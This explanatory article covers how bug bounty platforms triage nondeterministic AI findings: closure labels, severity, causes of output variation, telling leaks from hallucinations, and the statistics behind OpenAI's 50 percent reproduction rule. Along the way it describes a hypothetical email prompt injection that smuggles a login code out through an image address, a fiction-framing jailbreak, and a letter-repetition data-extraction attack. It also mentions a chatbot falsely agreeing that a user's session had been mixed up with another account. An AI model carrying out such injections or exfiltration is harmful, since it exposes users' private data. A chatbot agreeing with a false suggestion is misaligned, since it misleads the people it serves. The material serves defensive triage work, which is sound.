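# Triage of nondeterministic AI findings on bug bounty platforms

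## How an AI finding passes through a bounty platform, and why outputs vary

A bug bounty is a standing offer from a company to pay outsiders who find security flaws in its products and report them privately. Each company's program has its own rules about which products are in scope and what a flaw is worth. Many companies run their programs on a platform such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd or Intigriti, which hosts the submission form, keeps a score for every researcher and often supplies the staff who read reports first.

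Bug bounty platforms depend on someone else being able to reproduce what a researcher finds. Bugcrowd's *Earning Cash Rewards* defines a valid bug as an in-scope vulnerability that the triaging engineer or the program owner can reproduce. This is easy for a conventional flaw, such as a web address that shows one customer's invoice to any other customer, because the engineer can open the address and see the invoice. With a product built on a large language model, the engineer can follow the researcher's steps exactly and get a different answer.

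### The vocabulary of AI reports

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in something the model reads for its user, such as a job application containing an instruction in white type for a recruiter's assistant to rank the applicant first. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer has told it to refuse. For example, a user who was refused working malware might get the code by saying it is for a novel. *Data exfiltration* means sending a victim's private data to a place the attacker controls, as when an assistant puts a password-reset code into a request to the attacker's server. A *hallucination* is fluent output that the model has invented, such as a home address that belongs to nobody.

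Hallucination matters to triage because a report of leaked data may contain no real data. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty* guide advises companies to list harmless hallucinations as out of scope and to pay higher-tier rewards for prompt injections that expose private data.

### From submission to payment

In a hypothetical case, a researcher tests a mail assistant that summarizes its user's inbox. The researcher sends a test account an email whose hidden text tells the assistant to end its summary with an image and to put the newest login code from the inbox in the image's web address. When the assistant follows these instructions, the mail application loads the image, and the code appears in the researcher's server logs. This happens in about three out of ten attempts. The researcher reports this to a HackerOne program that pays for the platform's triage service.

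According to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*, an AI agent first reviews each submission, typically within 5 to 15 minutes. It then forwards the report to the validation team, passes it to a human intake analyst, or acts alone, which can mean asking the researcher for more information or closing the report as duplicate, informative, spam or not applicable. HackerOne's *Agentic Signal Enrichment*, however, describes a tool for the same stage that only makes recommendations to human reviewers.

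A report that survives intake goes to a HackerOne analyst, who tries to reproduce the flaw. If this succeeds, the analyst writes a summary with clear steps, suggests a severity using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (a standard scale from 0 to 10), proposes an award from the program's bounty table and sends the report to the vendor. The vendor's engineers then do their own check. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, for instance, instructs staff to "trust but verify" the platform's validation, recalculate the severity and decide whether the report is a duplicate or out of scope. HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* gives typical times of two to four business days for triage, another four to ten days for the vendor's review, and payment about two weeks after submission.

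Bugcrowd's sequence is similar. Its engineers review nearly every submission first. Bugcrowd's *Managed Triage Guide* (2023) states that a report moves to the program owner once the engineers have confirmed that it is valid, in scope, unique and replicable. The owner sets the reward and the final status.

A report that fails at first-line triage may therefore never reach anyone who works on the product. Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons* lists the closures its triagers can make before the vendor's team gets involved: duplicate, informative, spam, out of scope and not applicable. The stated purpose is to reduce noise, and HackerOne's *Hai Triage* puts the invalid share of submissions at 60 to 80 percent. Vendors can still see the closed reports, but they have to look for them. HackerOne shows all submissions and statuses in the customer's inbox, and Bugcrowd has told customers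 that they can also see reports in a non-accepted state.

### What the closure states mean

The platforms share most of their labels but differ on what the labels cover. The table is based on HackerOne's *Report States*, Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* and Intigriti's list.

| Closure | HackerOne | Bugcrowd | Intigriti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The vendor has fixed the flaw | The vendor has fixed the flaw | The vendor has confirmed the fix |
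| Duplicate | Someone reported it earlier, the vendor already knew, or one fix covers several reports | Same issue as an earlier report or known issue; takes on that issue's status | Another submission already covers it |
| Informative | Valid information that needs no action; often covers accepted risk | Reproducible, but the vendor will not fix it ("informational") | Useful, but not a distinct exploitable flaw |
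| Not applicable | No valid reproducible issue and no demonstrated security effect | Does not apply to the application | Not reproducible, incorrect, or not a security flaw |
| Not reproducible | No separate state | The triager could not reproduce it at this time | No separate state; falls under not applicable |
| Out of scope | No separate state; often closed as informative | Outside the program's brief | An asset or flaw type that the policy excludes |
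| Spam | Not a legitimate vulnerability, or abusive | Not in the list | Irrelevant, nonsensical or abusive |

Suppose a triager tries the mail-assistant attack twice and sees two ordinary summaries. The natural label is "Not Reproducible" on Bugcrowd and "Not Applicable" on Intigriti. A HackerOne analyst might also choose "Not Applicable", or might first move the report to "Needs More Info", where it closes as "Informative" if it stays longer than 30 days.

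A "Not Reproducible" label does not establish that anyone tried to reproduce the finding. Bugcrowd has told researchers that it will apply the label if they cannot demonstrate or explain a genuine security risk, which is a judgment about impact. Its "informational" label is also ambiguous, because Bugcrowd's page for customers lists it under accepted reports, while the page for researchers lists it under rejected ones.

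None of the three platforms has a separate state for expected behavior. A vendor that considers the reported behavior intentional has to mark the report as informative or not applicable or, on Bugcrowd, give it the lowest severity rating.

### Severity ratings

Bugcrowd rates severity from P1 to P5. The definitions below condense Bugcrowd's *Vulnerability Priority*; the points count towards a researcher's standing on the platform.

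| Rating | Definition | Points, first report | Points, duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, critical | Gives an ordinary user administrator rights, or allows remote code execution, financial theft and the like | 40 | 10 |
| P2, high | Affects the security of the software and the processes it supports | 20 | 5 |
| P3, medium | Affects multiple users and needs little or no user interaction | 10 | 0 |
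| P4, low | Affects single users and needs interaction or significant prerequisites | 5 | 0 |
| P5, informational | Not exploitable, by design, or an acceptable business risk | 0 | 0 |

None of these definitions covers how often an attack works. A triager could rate the mail-assistant flaw P3, because anyone with an inbox can receive the email, or P4, because the victim must ask for a summary and the assistant must then comply. HackerOne's AI guide instead gives example ratings, including medium for disclosure of another user's sensitive information, with a sample payment of $1,500.

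### What a closure costs the researcher

Under HackerOne's guide, a vulnerability must be reproducible and previously unknown to earn a bounty. Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* reward only the first person to report an issue, and only if the issue "triggers a code or configuration change". The terms leave open whether retraining a model would count as such a change.

Triage decisions also affect a researcher's reputation over time. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, every researcher starts with 100 points. They gain 7 for a triaged or resolved report, gain nothing for an informative closure, and lose 5 for a not-applicable closure or 10 for spam. A researcher also loses 5 points for a duplicate of a not-applicable report, so one mistaken closure can penalize the next person who reports the same flaw.

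Programs can also require a minimum "signal", which HackerOne's *Signal and Impact* defines as average reputation per report. One resolved report and one not-applicable closure average 1.0, and programs can set the minimum anywhere from −1.0 to 7.0. Researchers below a program's minimum get three trial reports, shared across all such programs. HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions* explains that researchers do not get a trial report back if it is closed as informative, not applicable or spam, and that those who use up all three are paused from those programs for up to 90 days. Newcomers can therefore lose access through informative closures, even though these don't lower their reputation.

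Other scoring systems treat the same labels differently. Microsoft counts a "No Repro" closure as an invalid report in its accuracy score. Bugcrowd uses "not applicable" for high-impact reports that are out of scope, so that the researcher isn't penalized.

The researcher also gives up control over publication, even if the report is rejected. HackerOne requires the program's explicit approval before a researcher publishes details, including when a report is closed as informative, duplicate or not applicable. However, one of its disclosure settings publishes resolved reports by default within 30 days of a request. Under its terms, Bugcrowd treats all submissions as the program owner's confidential information unless the brief states otherwise. It advises anyone who wants to keep disclosure rights over an out-of-scope flaw to report it directly to the owner.

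Researchers can contest a closure on both platforms. HackerOne offers mediation, and Bugcrowd reviews disputed reports on request. If Bugcrowd wrongly marked a report not applicable and the program later pays someone else for the same issue, Bugcrowd pays the first researcher from its "Make It Right" fund.

### Why the same prompt gives different results

The most familiar cause is deliberate. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

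p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. Raising T makes the probabilities more even, while lowering it concentrates them on the highest-scoring tokens. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities.

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe a toy customer-support agent with four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. At a temperature of 1, scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 63.7, 20.2, 14.2 and 1.9 percent. The probability of the first option rises to 86.9 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45.3 percent at 2.0. The model computes the next scores from text that includes each drawn token, so an unlikely draw near the start can change the rest of the answer.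 Fixing the starting point of the random number generator makes the draws repeatable if everything else stays the same. A triager using a consumer chat window usually cannot do this.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, because the software then always takes the highest-scoring token, but a shared server can still return different outputs for the same input. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a graphics chip repeating the same multiplication on the same data returns identical bits every time. According to the passage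 that Willison (2025) quotes from the post, the load on the server varies, and the batch size varies with it.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect on small open models. They compared 32,640 word choices that one model made when processing inputs alone with the same choices made in a batch of 32. The top choice changed 62 times, or 0.19 percent, and never changed between two runs without batching. All 62 changes occurred where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other.

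Small rates of difference add up over a long answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8 percent of the answers differed somewhere between the two conditions before the researchers applied their remedy. The mechanism also applies to commercial products, but these percentages do not, because even within one model the effect vanished at certain input lengths. Related mechanisms can also make outputs vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examined caching, the reuse of stored calculations from earlier requests. Each request was sent alone to rule out batching, and with the cache switched off the outputs repeated token for token.

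The remaining causes lie in the product around the model:

- **Silent updates.** Providers change models for safety, cost or infrastructure reasons, often without notice, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 access points from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, where users might expect more stability.
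- **Staged rollouts.** A vendor may give a new version to some accounts before others, so the researcher and the triager can be using different models under one name on the same afternoon.
- **Memory and account settings.** Many assistants add saved facts, earlier conversations and the user's preferences to the prompt. Two people who type the same sentence then send the model different text.
- **Changing web content.** If the attack sits on a web page, the page may have changed, or a search may no longer return it.
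- **Safety filters.** Separate software may block a request or a reply, or trigger a second attempt. A small difference in wording can decide whether the filter reacts, and the vendor can adjust it at any time.

### Variation that averages out, and changes that do not

Repeated attempts help with some of these causes but not others. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) distinguishes performance fluctuations, which are temporary and reversible, from silent updates, which can alter a service's behavior permanently. Variation from sampling and batching behaves like the fluctuations. Over enough attempts, the share of successes settles near the attack's success rate, but failing twice is only weak evidence against an attack that works 30 percent of the time. If an update has stopped the attack, the triager can't reproduce the old result with any number of attempts unless the vendor has kept the old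 version.

Differences in accounts, rollouts or web pages can also keep a triager from reproducing a finding, but matching the original conditions brings the result back. For example, a triager whose account lacks a memory feature may never see an attack that depends on it succeed, however often they retry, even though the attack still works against customers who have the feature.

These failures look identical to the triager. The researcher can help tell them apart by rerunning the attack in the same hour as the triager. If the researcher still succeeds three times in ten and the triager has failed twenty times, their conditions probably differ. If both now fail every time, the product has probably changed, and the original recordings and logs become the main evidence. The change may not have fixed the underlying flaw, since an update can block one wording of an attack while others still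 work. HackerOne's AI guide advises programs to freeze non-critical updates during a bounty period and to announce emergency patches, so that researchers are not testing "moving targets".

### The variable part and the fixed part of a flaw

Hydari and Iqbal separate what a model writes from what the surrounding software does with it. In their notation, the model produces an output Y, a parser turns Y into an action A, and the environment returns a result. In the mail-assistant flaw, only the model's output varies. The model follows the hidden text and writes the image address in about three summaries out of ten. Whenever the address appears in a summary, the application loads the image and sends the login code with the request.

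The triager can test the fixed part without the injection by giving the application a prepared summary that already contains the image address and checking whether the server at that address receives a request. The request should arrive on the first attempt. Repairing this part is also more dependable than training the model to resist hidden instructions, which might cut the success rate from 30 percent to 5. If the application refuses to load images from unapproved servers, the data cannot leave by this route even when the model obeys the instructions.

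The division between variable model output and fixed software behavior doesn't always hold. Hydari and Iqbal note that retries, timeouts and fallback paths can make the software's behavior vary too. An ordinary jailbreak may have no fixed part to test, because the harm is in the text itself. In that case, the only thing to reproduce is how often the model writes that text.

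## Closed as not reproducible: a suspected data leak in ChatGPT

In 2026 the researcher Adam Uzonyi reported that ChatGPT had shown him what looked like another person's medical data. A reviewer closed the report as not reproducible, but OpenAI later reopened it, rated it critical and paid him. This account comes from Uzonyi's own *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (2026), which he wrote from the platform's activity log and published on the report's Bugcrowd disclosure page. A cross-tenant failure is a failure to keep apart the data of customers who share the same servers. OpenAI has not published the root cause.

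### Three reports and a reversal

Uzonyi, who runs a programming school, writes that he was using ChatGPT for ordinary purposes, not trying to attack it. One reply contained detailed health information that came from neither his account nor his uploads. He reported this as a possible access-control flaw of a common kind, in which an application returns a record without checking who requested it.

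The reviewer wrote that the report didn't contain enough information to replicate the finding, and asked for proof of impact. The "not reproducible" label alone does not show whether anyone tried to replicate it.

Uzonyi then filed a second report, insisting that the data was real. Reviewers marked it as a duplicate, so the first report's rejection applied to it too. In a third report, with a title beginning with "URGENT", he called the problem a prompt injection. He has since dropped that description because nobody had injected any text.

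The reversal came after what OpenAI's reviewer described as a broader internal follow-up review. According to the message in the log, this review validated an underlying technical issue that "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI set the severity to P1, paid $2,000 and marked the report as resolved. When Uzonyi asked to publish, OpenAI replied that its analysis after the fix was still under way and allowed him to say only that he had submitted a report and received an award. His text is now on a public page, but it still opens with a notice that nobody may post it without written approval.

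### What OpenAI confirmed

According to Uzonyi, OpenAI acknowledged that he had seen unexpected output that appeared to contain potentially sensitive information unrelated to his conversation, and said it had fixed the underlying issue. He says OpenAI did not confirm that the content was authentic, belonged to another user or contained any personal information.

In his abstract, however, Uzonyi writes that the vendor confirmed the output was another user's real data. This contradicts the denial, which is safer to rely on because it is more specific and weakens his own case.

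He also contradicts himself about how OpenAI reached its decision. He writes in one passage that validation depended on a check of internal logs, but later calls the log check an "unconfirmed inference" drawn from the nature of the data. He had no access to OpenAI's systems, so he could not have seen what the reviewers did.

Uzonyi's account of hallucination's role in the first closure is an interpretation. He argues that triagers tend to treat strange output as a model artifact, but the recorded reason for the closure is missing information. Asking for that information was fair if the first report lacked a way to repeat the finding. Uzonyi maintains that only the rigor of the review changed between rejection and acceptance, but he withholds the prompts and technical steps, so outsiders can't compare what the three reports contained.

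Uzonyi offers two possible causes. A fault in the cache could attach one user's stored calculations to another user's request, so that the model continues from text it should never have received. The other possibility is a fault in searching uploaded files. Many AI products cut a file into pieces, store a numerical representation of each piece and label it with the file's owner. If a search ignores that label, it can return pieces of another user's file. Uzonyi prefers neither explanation and ran no controlled, repeated tests to distinguish them.

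A suspected leak can turn out to be a different kind of bug. In May 2025 another researcher told OpenAI that its transcription service was returning replies meant for other users. The replies were coherent and came in several languages, and one was a detailed financial report on a real company in Kazakhstan. OpenAI's security staff found a real bug with a harmless explanation. When a recording exceeded a length limit, the software discarded the entire input, and the model generated a reply from a random first word. The researcher then noticed that most of the financial figures were suspiciously round and did not match public filings, withdrew the claim and apologized.

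OpenAI's statement that the issue in Uzonyi's report was validated and fixed would also fit a bug of that kind. The P1 rating and the payment don't confirm a real exposure, but they make one more likely, since a program has little reason to pay a critical award for invented text.

### Telling a leak from a hallucination

Hallucinations can involve real people. Fortune (2025) reported a complaint by a Norwegian man who had asked ChatGPT who he was and got a response falsely stating that he had been convicted of murder. A real name in the output is therefore weak evidence of a leak.

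*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small and old model, produced an average of 1,632 distinct strings per run that looked like email addresses, of which 27 matched addresses in its training data. For phone numbers, 15 out of 939 matched. In both cases, fewer than 2 percent of the apparent disclosures were real. The rate will differ for ChatGPT, but nobody could have picked out the 27 real addresses by their appearance.

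A match with a real record doesn't prove a leak between live sessions either, because the model may have memorized the record in training. In *People are uploading their medical records to AI chatbots* (2025), a data privacy expert told The Star that a company could train on medical data that one person uploads, and a later model could reveal it to someone who asks about that person. OpenAI said that it works to minimize this possibility. Such an output would be a serious privacy failure, but fixing it would mean changing the training data or the model, while fixing a leak between live sessions would mean changing the servers.

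Asking the model where the text came from does not help. In *That message was meant for someone else*, the Daily Dot describes a woman who made a grocery list in ChatGPT's voice mode and left it running in silence. The transcript then showed her introducing a symposium under another name. She asked whether her session had been mixed up with another account, and ChatGPT said it had. The Daily Dot thinks both the transcript and ChatGPT's answer were probably hallucinated, because speech systems often invent words from silence and chatbots tend to agree with a suggestion.

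Trying the same file in a different product doesn't establish whether data leaked, either. In *ChatGPT Generated Unrelated Student Information When Summarizing a PDF*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user reports receiving a stranger's student record instead of a summary. The user gave the same file to Grok, a rival chatbot, and got a correct summary. Grok's summary shows that the file was readable, but ChatGPT could still have invented, memorized or leaked the record.

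For a related reason, a failed rerun provides almost no evidence about whether the record was invented or leaked, because the triager should expect one either way. An invented record will usually come out differently the next time, because the model draws its words at random. A leaked record will usually not return either if the leak depended on a stranger's request reaching the same server at the same moment. A real effect may also fail to reappear in a handful of attempts, but that is a separate problem.

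Whether a record is invented or leaked also determines where the report belongs. OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities, excludes hallucinations, and Google (2023) likewise listed hallucinations in a user's own session as out of scope. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which covers misuse and harmful behavior, sends reports of access to data beyond a user's permissions to the separate Security Bug Bounty. By guessing that a record is invented, a triager in effect also decides whether the report is in scope, before anyone has looked for the record's origin.

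### A disputed report to Google

A complaint about Google's bounty program appears at first to be a second example. In *Training Data Vomit* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a researcher claims to have made the Gemini assistant in Google Search emit memorized training data by having it print the letter A 1.5 million times and then tell jokes. The researcher says the output included working web code, a personal blog post, and real names and email addresses, and that Google dismissed it all as hallucination.

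The article does not support that last claim. The report it describes was closed as "Intended Behavior", and the triager said it contained no clear attack scenario. The word "hallucination" comes from the researcher's paraphrase and from a timeline labeled as fiction. The article is also inconsistent about when the supposed silent patch happened. The researcher places it almost immediately after the report, but also writes that the attack had stopped working over a month earlier. Many of the screenshots, however, are dated in the two days before publication.

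The researcher's main technical argument is that models do not hallucinate functional code or coherent personal writing. This is wrong, because language models routinely produce new text of both kinds. A word-for-word match with an older document would be much better evidence. The output could in principle be memorized data, since *ChatGPT appears to have leaked private conversations* (Android Authority, 2024) reports that researchers extracted private training data from ChatGPT in November 2023. But the Google report remains one researcher's claim, and we can learn little from it about how Google separates leaks from invented text.

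### Checking logs instead of rerunning the prompt

A leak that OpenAI did confirm shows how an investigation can succeed without reproduction. In March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced this to a fault in how its servers fetched user information from a cache:

1. The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache. Each request put a question into a connection and then took the answer out.
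2. If a user's request was canceled between those two steps, the answer stayed behind in the connection.
3. The next request to use the connection, from an unrelated user, could pick up the leftover answer.
4. The mismatch usually caused an error. Occasionally the leftover data had the type the server expected, and the second user saw it.

At 1 a.m. on March 20, a server change sharply increased the number of canceled requests, so every connection had a small probability of returning the wrong data. The same bug may have exposed payment-related details of 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. A triager who opened the same billing page would very probably have seen their own details. OpenAI instead identified the affected users by running programs over its logs and combining several data sources.

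Language models don't write billing pages, so hallucination was not a possible explanation there. Uzonyi's data appeared in a model's reply, which has more possible explanations. The table lists the expected result of each check.

| Origin of the text | Rerunning the prompt | Comparing with real records | Checking the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model invented it | Usually gives different text | No match, apart from chance details | Text absent from what the model received |
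| The model memorized it in training | May give the same text again | Match | Text absent from what the model received |
| It came from another user's file or session | Usually gives nothing if the conditions were narrow | Match | Text present in the input, or signs of a server fault |
| An intruder used the account | Irrelevant, as the text is in the chat history | May match | Logins from an unfamiliar place |

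The last row describes a case from January 2024. A ChatGPT user found unfamiliar conversations in his history, including login credentials from a pharmacy support system. Android Authority reported that OpenAI concluded someone had stolen the user's password and used his account. According to Ars Technica's updated article, preserved in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI found that the conversations were created from Sri Lanka at about the same time as successful logins from there. Checking whether the credentials were real could have suggested a leak between users, but the login records indicated an intruder.

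The user doubted this explanation, and ChatGPT gave him no way to review his own logins. Log checks are generally weak in this way because the vendor holds the evidence and has an interest in the answer. *PrivacyXray* (2025), a paper on detecting memorized private data, similarly distinguishes outsiders, who see a model's words and their probabilities, from operators, who can inspect its internal state. Someone using an ordinary chat window sees only the words.

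The vendor's logs can also be misleading. If ChatGPT's file search returned pieces of a stranger's document, a record of the full input should contain them. But the logged input might look normal if the fault was in the cache, because the server would have swapped the stored calculations without changing the input. An engineer who found nothing foreign in the input would still have to check which cached data the request had used.

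### Routing leak reports to someone with log access

Uzonyi proposes a separate process for reports that allege exposure of another person's data. A reviewer with access to the vendor's logs would examine each report before anyone could close it as not reproducible. He adds that detailed, internally consistent personal data should trigger this check, because a model would be unlikely to invent such data.

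That last argument is too strong, because the Kazakh financial report was detailed and coherent but false. Detail can still help a program decide which reports to check first. Suppose a program receives 100 leak claims in a year and two are real. If both real claims and half of the false ones contain detailed records, and the program forwards only those, the vendor receives 51 reports, of which two (about 4 percent) are real. At an hour per check, finding the two critical flaws takes 51 hours, which many security teams would accept. These figures are hypothetical, and the hours could rise quickly if researchers learned that including an invented medical record guarantees that the vendor's engineers will check a report.

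Some of the filtering could happen before a person opens any logs. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) describes such a procedure for personal data in generated code. A model screens out placeholders and implausible strings, a GitHub search looks for the remaining values, and two of the researchers independently inspect the matches. The search works because the originals are public. Medical records have no public index, so the vendor would have to search private data.

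The effect on privacy depends on how far that search goes. Looking up the reporter's own request exposes little that the reporter has not already submitted, and may be enough for many reports. Searching other customers' files for a matching name is far more intrusive, and when the record is invented, the vendor has searched them needlessly. A program could search other customers' files only if the first lookup turns up something unexplained, and then use an automated exact-match search that returns only yes or no. Platform triagers should not have this access, since letting a Bugcrowd contractor read ChatGPT conversations would create a new exposure. The proposal therefore works only if the platform, which usually reproduces reports before forwarding them, forwards these unreproduced.

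Staff at Cursor, an AI code editor, took roughly this approach in November 2025, when a user reported a possible data breach in *Chat responses leaking other user's content?*, a thread on the company's forum. They replied that hallucination was a possible cause but that the team would analyze the request logs anyway. The forum's template calls for a request ID "with privacy disabled", which suggests that staff can see less when the privacy setting is on.

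In some products, the logs may not exist. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reports that Anthropic has introduced a system for businesses that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. If a vendor keeps no copy of a request, nobody can later look up what the model received. The vendor can still test whether data leaks between customers by planting a long random string in one test account and trying to retrieve it from another under heavy load. A model has practically no chance of guessing such a string, so a single appearance in the second account would prove a leak.

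## OpenAI's 50 percent rule and the arithmetic of reproduction

A triager can use logs to determine whether a stranger's record reached a conversation. To check a report that an attacker can take over an AI agent, the triager usually has to rerun the attack, and the result depends on how often the attack works and how many times the triager tries it. For one class of these reports, OpenAI requires the attack to succeed at least half the time.

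### What the Safety Bug Bounty accepts

OpenAI (2026) opened its public Safety Bug Bounty on March 25 to collect reports of abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. The first category covers agents, which are products that take actions for the user, such as ChatGPT Agent or an AI browser. A researcher can report third-party text that "reliably" hijacks a victim's agent and makes it perform a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. OpenAI requires this behavior to be "reproducible at least 50% of the time."

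The 50 percent rule applies only to prompt injection. For other harmful actions by an agent, OpenAI asks that the harm be plausible and material but sets no reproduction rate. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on them.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, the program also requires an issue to be consistently reproducible, to lie in the design or implementation of a current product, and to have clear steps that would address it. Any victim account must be a test account belonging to the researcher. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a top reward of $7,500 for high-severity issues that reproduce consistently.

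*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an exception to the 50 percent rule from OpenAI's program page. OpenAI is willing to "accept partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", but the researcher then has to show that the result is not "a one-off fluke".

The hypothetical mail-assistant attack, which sends out a login code in three attempts out of ten, would fall below the 50 percent threshold. Its finder could still argue for the exception, because a stolen login code can give an attacker the whole account. It is hard to predict whether that argument would succeed, because the exception as quoted has no lower limit. OpenAI's announcement also does not specify how many attempts the 50 percent is measured over, who has to make them, or whether each one needs a fresh session.

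Both wordings were current in June 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, describes November changes to OpenAI's separate Security Bug Bounty, which now pays up to $30,000 before bonuses for critical flaws in core products. She mentions no change to the safety program's threshold. The November changes do reward reliability through a multiplier for high-quality reports. OpenAI reasons that a reliable proof of concept isolates the bug and shows engineers when an attacker can exploit it.

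### What a run of failures shows

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on every attempt, and no attempt influences another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so the probability that k attempts all fail is

(1 − p)^k

and the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a 95 percent chance of seeing the attack work once, the triager needs (1 − p)^k to be no more than 0.05, which means

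k ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up to a whole number.

In *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, Pan gives an attack that succeeds 8 percent of the time as an example of one that programs should take seriously. A triager who tries such an attack ten times has a 43 percent chance (0.92^10) of failing every time, and would need 36 attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

| True success rate | Two attempts both fail | Ten attempts all fail | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success |
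|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 90% | 299 |
| 8% | 85% | 43% | 36 |
| 20% | 64% | 11% | 14 |
| 30% | 49% | 3% | 9 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% | 5 |

A triager doesn't know an attack's true success rate and has to infer its plausible range from the failures. After ten in a row, the usual method is to find the success rate at which ten straight failures would have only a 5 percent chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^10 equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 percent, which is the 95 percent upper bound. An attack that works one time in four would still fail ten times in a row about 6 percent of the time. For longer runs, dividing 3 by the number of failures gives nearly the same bound, so after 100 straight failures the upper bound is about 3 percent.

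Ten failures are therefore strong evidence that an attack falls below OpenAI's threshold, but weak evidence that it never works. Even five would be enough for many purposes, since an attack that succeeds 50 percent of the time has only a 3 percent chance of failing five times in a row. After five failures, a program could fairly tell the researcher that the attack appears to fall below its minimum success rate. If it instead closes the report as "not reproducible", the researcher may conclude that the triager thinks the attack never works.

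### Attacks near the 50 percent line

Successes make the arithmetic slightly longer. The probability of exactly s successes in k attempts is

C(k, s) · p^s · (1 − p)^(k − s)

where C(k, s) is the number of ways to choose which s of the k attempts succeed. Adding these terms from five to ten gives the chance of at least five successes in ten, which is the most obvious way to apply OpenAI's rule in a small test. An attack with a true rate of 40 percent passes that test 37 percent of the time. One with a true rate of 60 percent passes 83 percent of the time, so about one in six attacks of that strength would fail.

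A stricter program could ask for statistical evidence that the true success rate is above half. Under the common 5 percent standard, an attack that works exactly half the time must have less than a 5 percent chance of producing at least as many successes as the researcher reports. Eight successes in 10 attempts are not enough, because such an attack has a 5.5 percent chance of succeeding eight or more times. The researcher needs nine successes in 10 attempts, or 15 in 20.

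| True success rate | At least 5 of 10 | At least 9 of 10 | At least 15 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 62% | 1% | 2% |
| 60% | 83% | 5% | 13% |
| 80% | 99% | 38% | 80% |
| 90% | over 99% | 74% | 99% |

The stricter test would reject most attacks it was meant to admit. An attack that works 80 percent of the time, well above the 50 percent threshold, succeeds in at least nine of ten attempts in only 38 percent of tests. OpenAI's wording does not require this proof, and a program can make fewer wrong decisions by running more attempts. With 100 attempts and a pass mark of 50, an attack that works 40 percent of the time passes in about 3 percent of tests, and one that works 60 percent of the time fails in about 2 percent.

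More attempts do not correct for how the researcher chose the prompt. Someone who tries 20 wordings ten times each, when every wording works 30 percent of the time, has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one that succeeds five or more times. If the report contains only that wording and its score, it will appear to meet the threshold, but the triager's own attempts will probably fall short of it, even if both sides are honest. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the wording first, then running a new batch of attempts with it and reporting every result.

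The same practice helps with OpenAI's exception for probabilistic exploits, where the researcher has to rule out a fluke. What counts as a fluke depends on the attack. If a random code planted in a test inbox reaches the researcher's server, a single success proves that the route exists, but not how often it works. With two successes in 25 attempts, the observed rate is 8 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 1 to 26 percent. With eight successes in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to about 3.5 to 15 percent.

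When an agent might take a harmful action by mistake, such as deleting the wrong file, the action is harder to attribute to the attacker, so the researcher would also need runs without the injected text. If the agent deletes the file just as often in those runs, the injected text isn't the cause.

### When one attempt affects the next

The formula (1 − p)^k gives wrong answers when attempts depend on each other. Attempts in the same conversation are dependent because the model's earlier refusals become part of the input for its next answer. Saved memory can carry the same influence into a new conversation, and a vendor's filter may begin blocking an account after several suspicious requests. With the temperature at zero, reruns may be nearly identical, in which case ten give the triager little more information than one.

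Even a triager who opens a new session for each attempt can be misled if the attempts share other conditions, such as the account. Suppose an attack works 80 percent of the time on the one account in ten that has a certain feature, and never works on the rest. The average rate across all accounts is 8 percent. A triager who makes ten attempts from one randomly chosen account will see ten failures about 90 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent if every account were equally exposed. On accounts with the feature, the success rate is well above OpenAI's 50 percent threshold, so the researcher gains a lot by identifying the feature.

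### Repeated attempts in system cards

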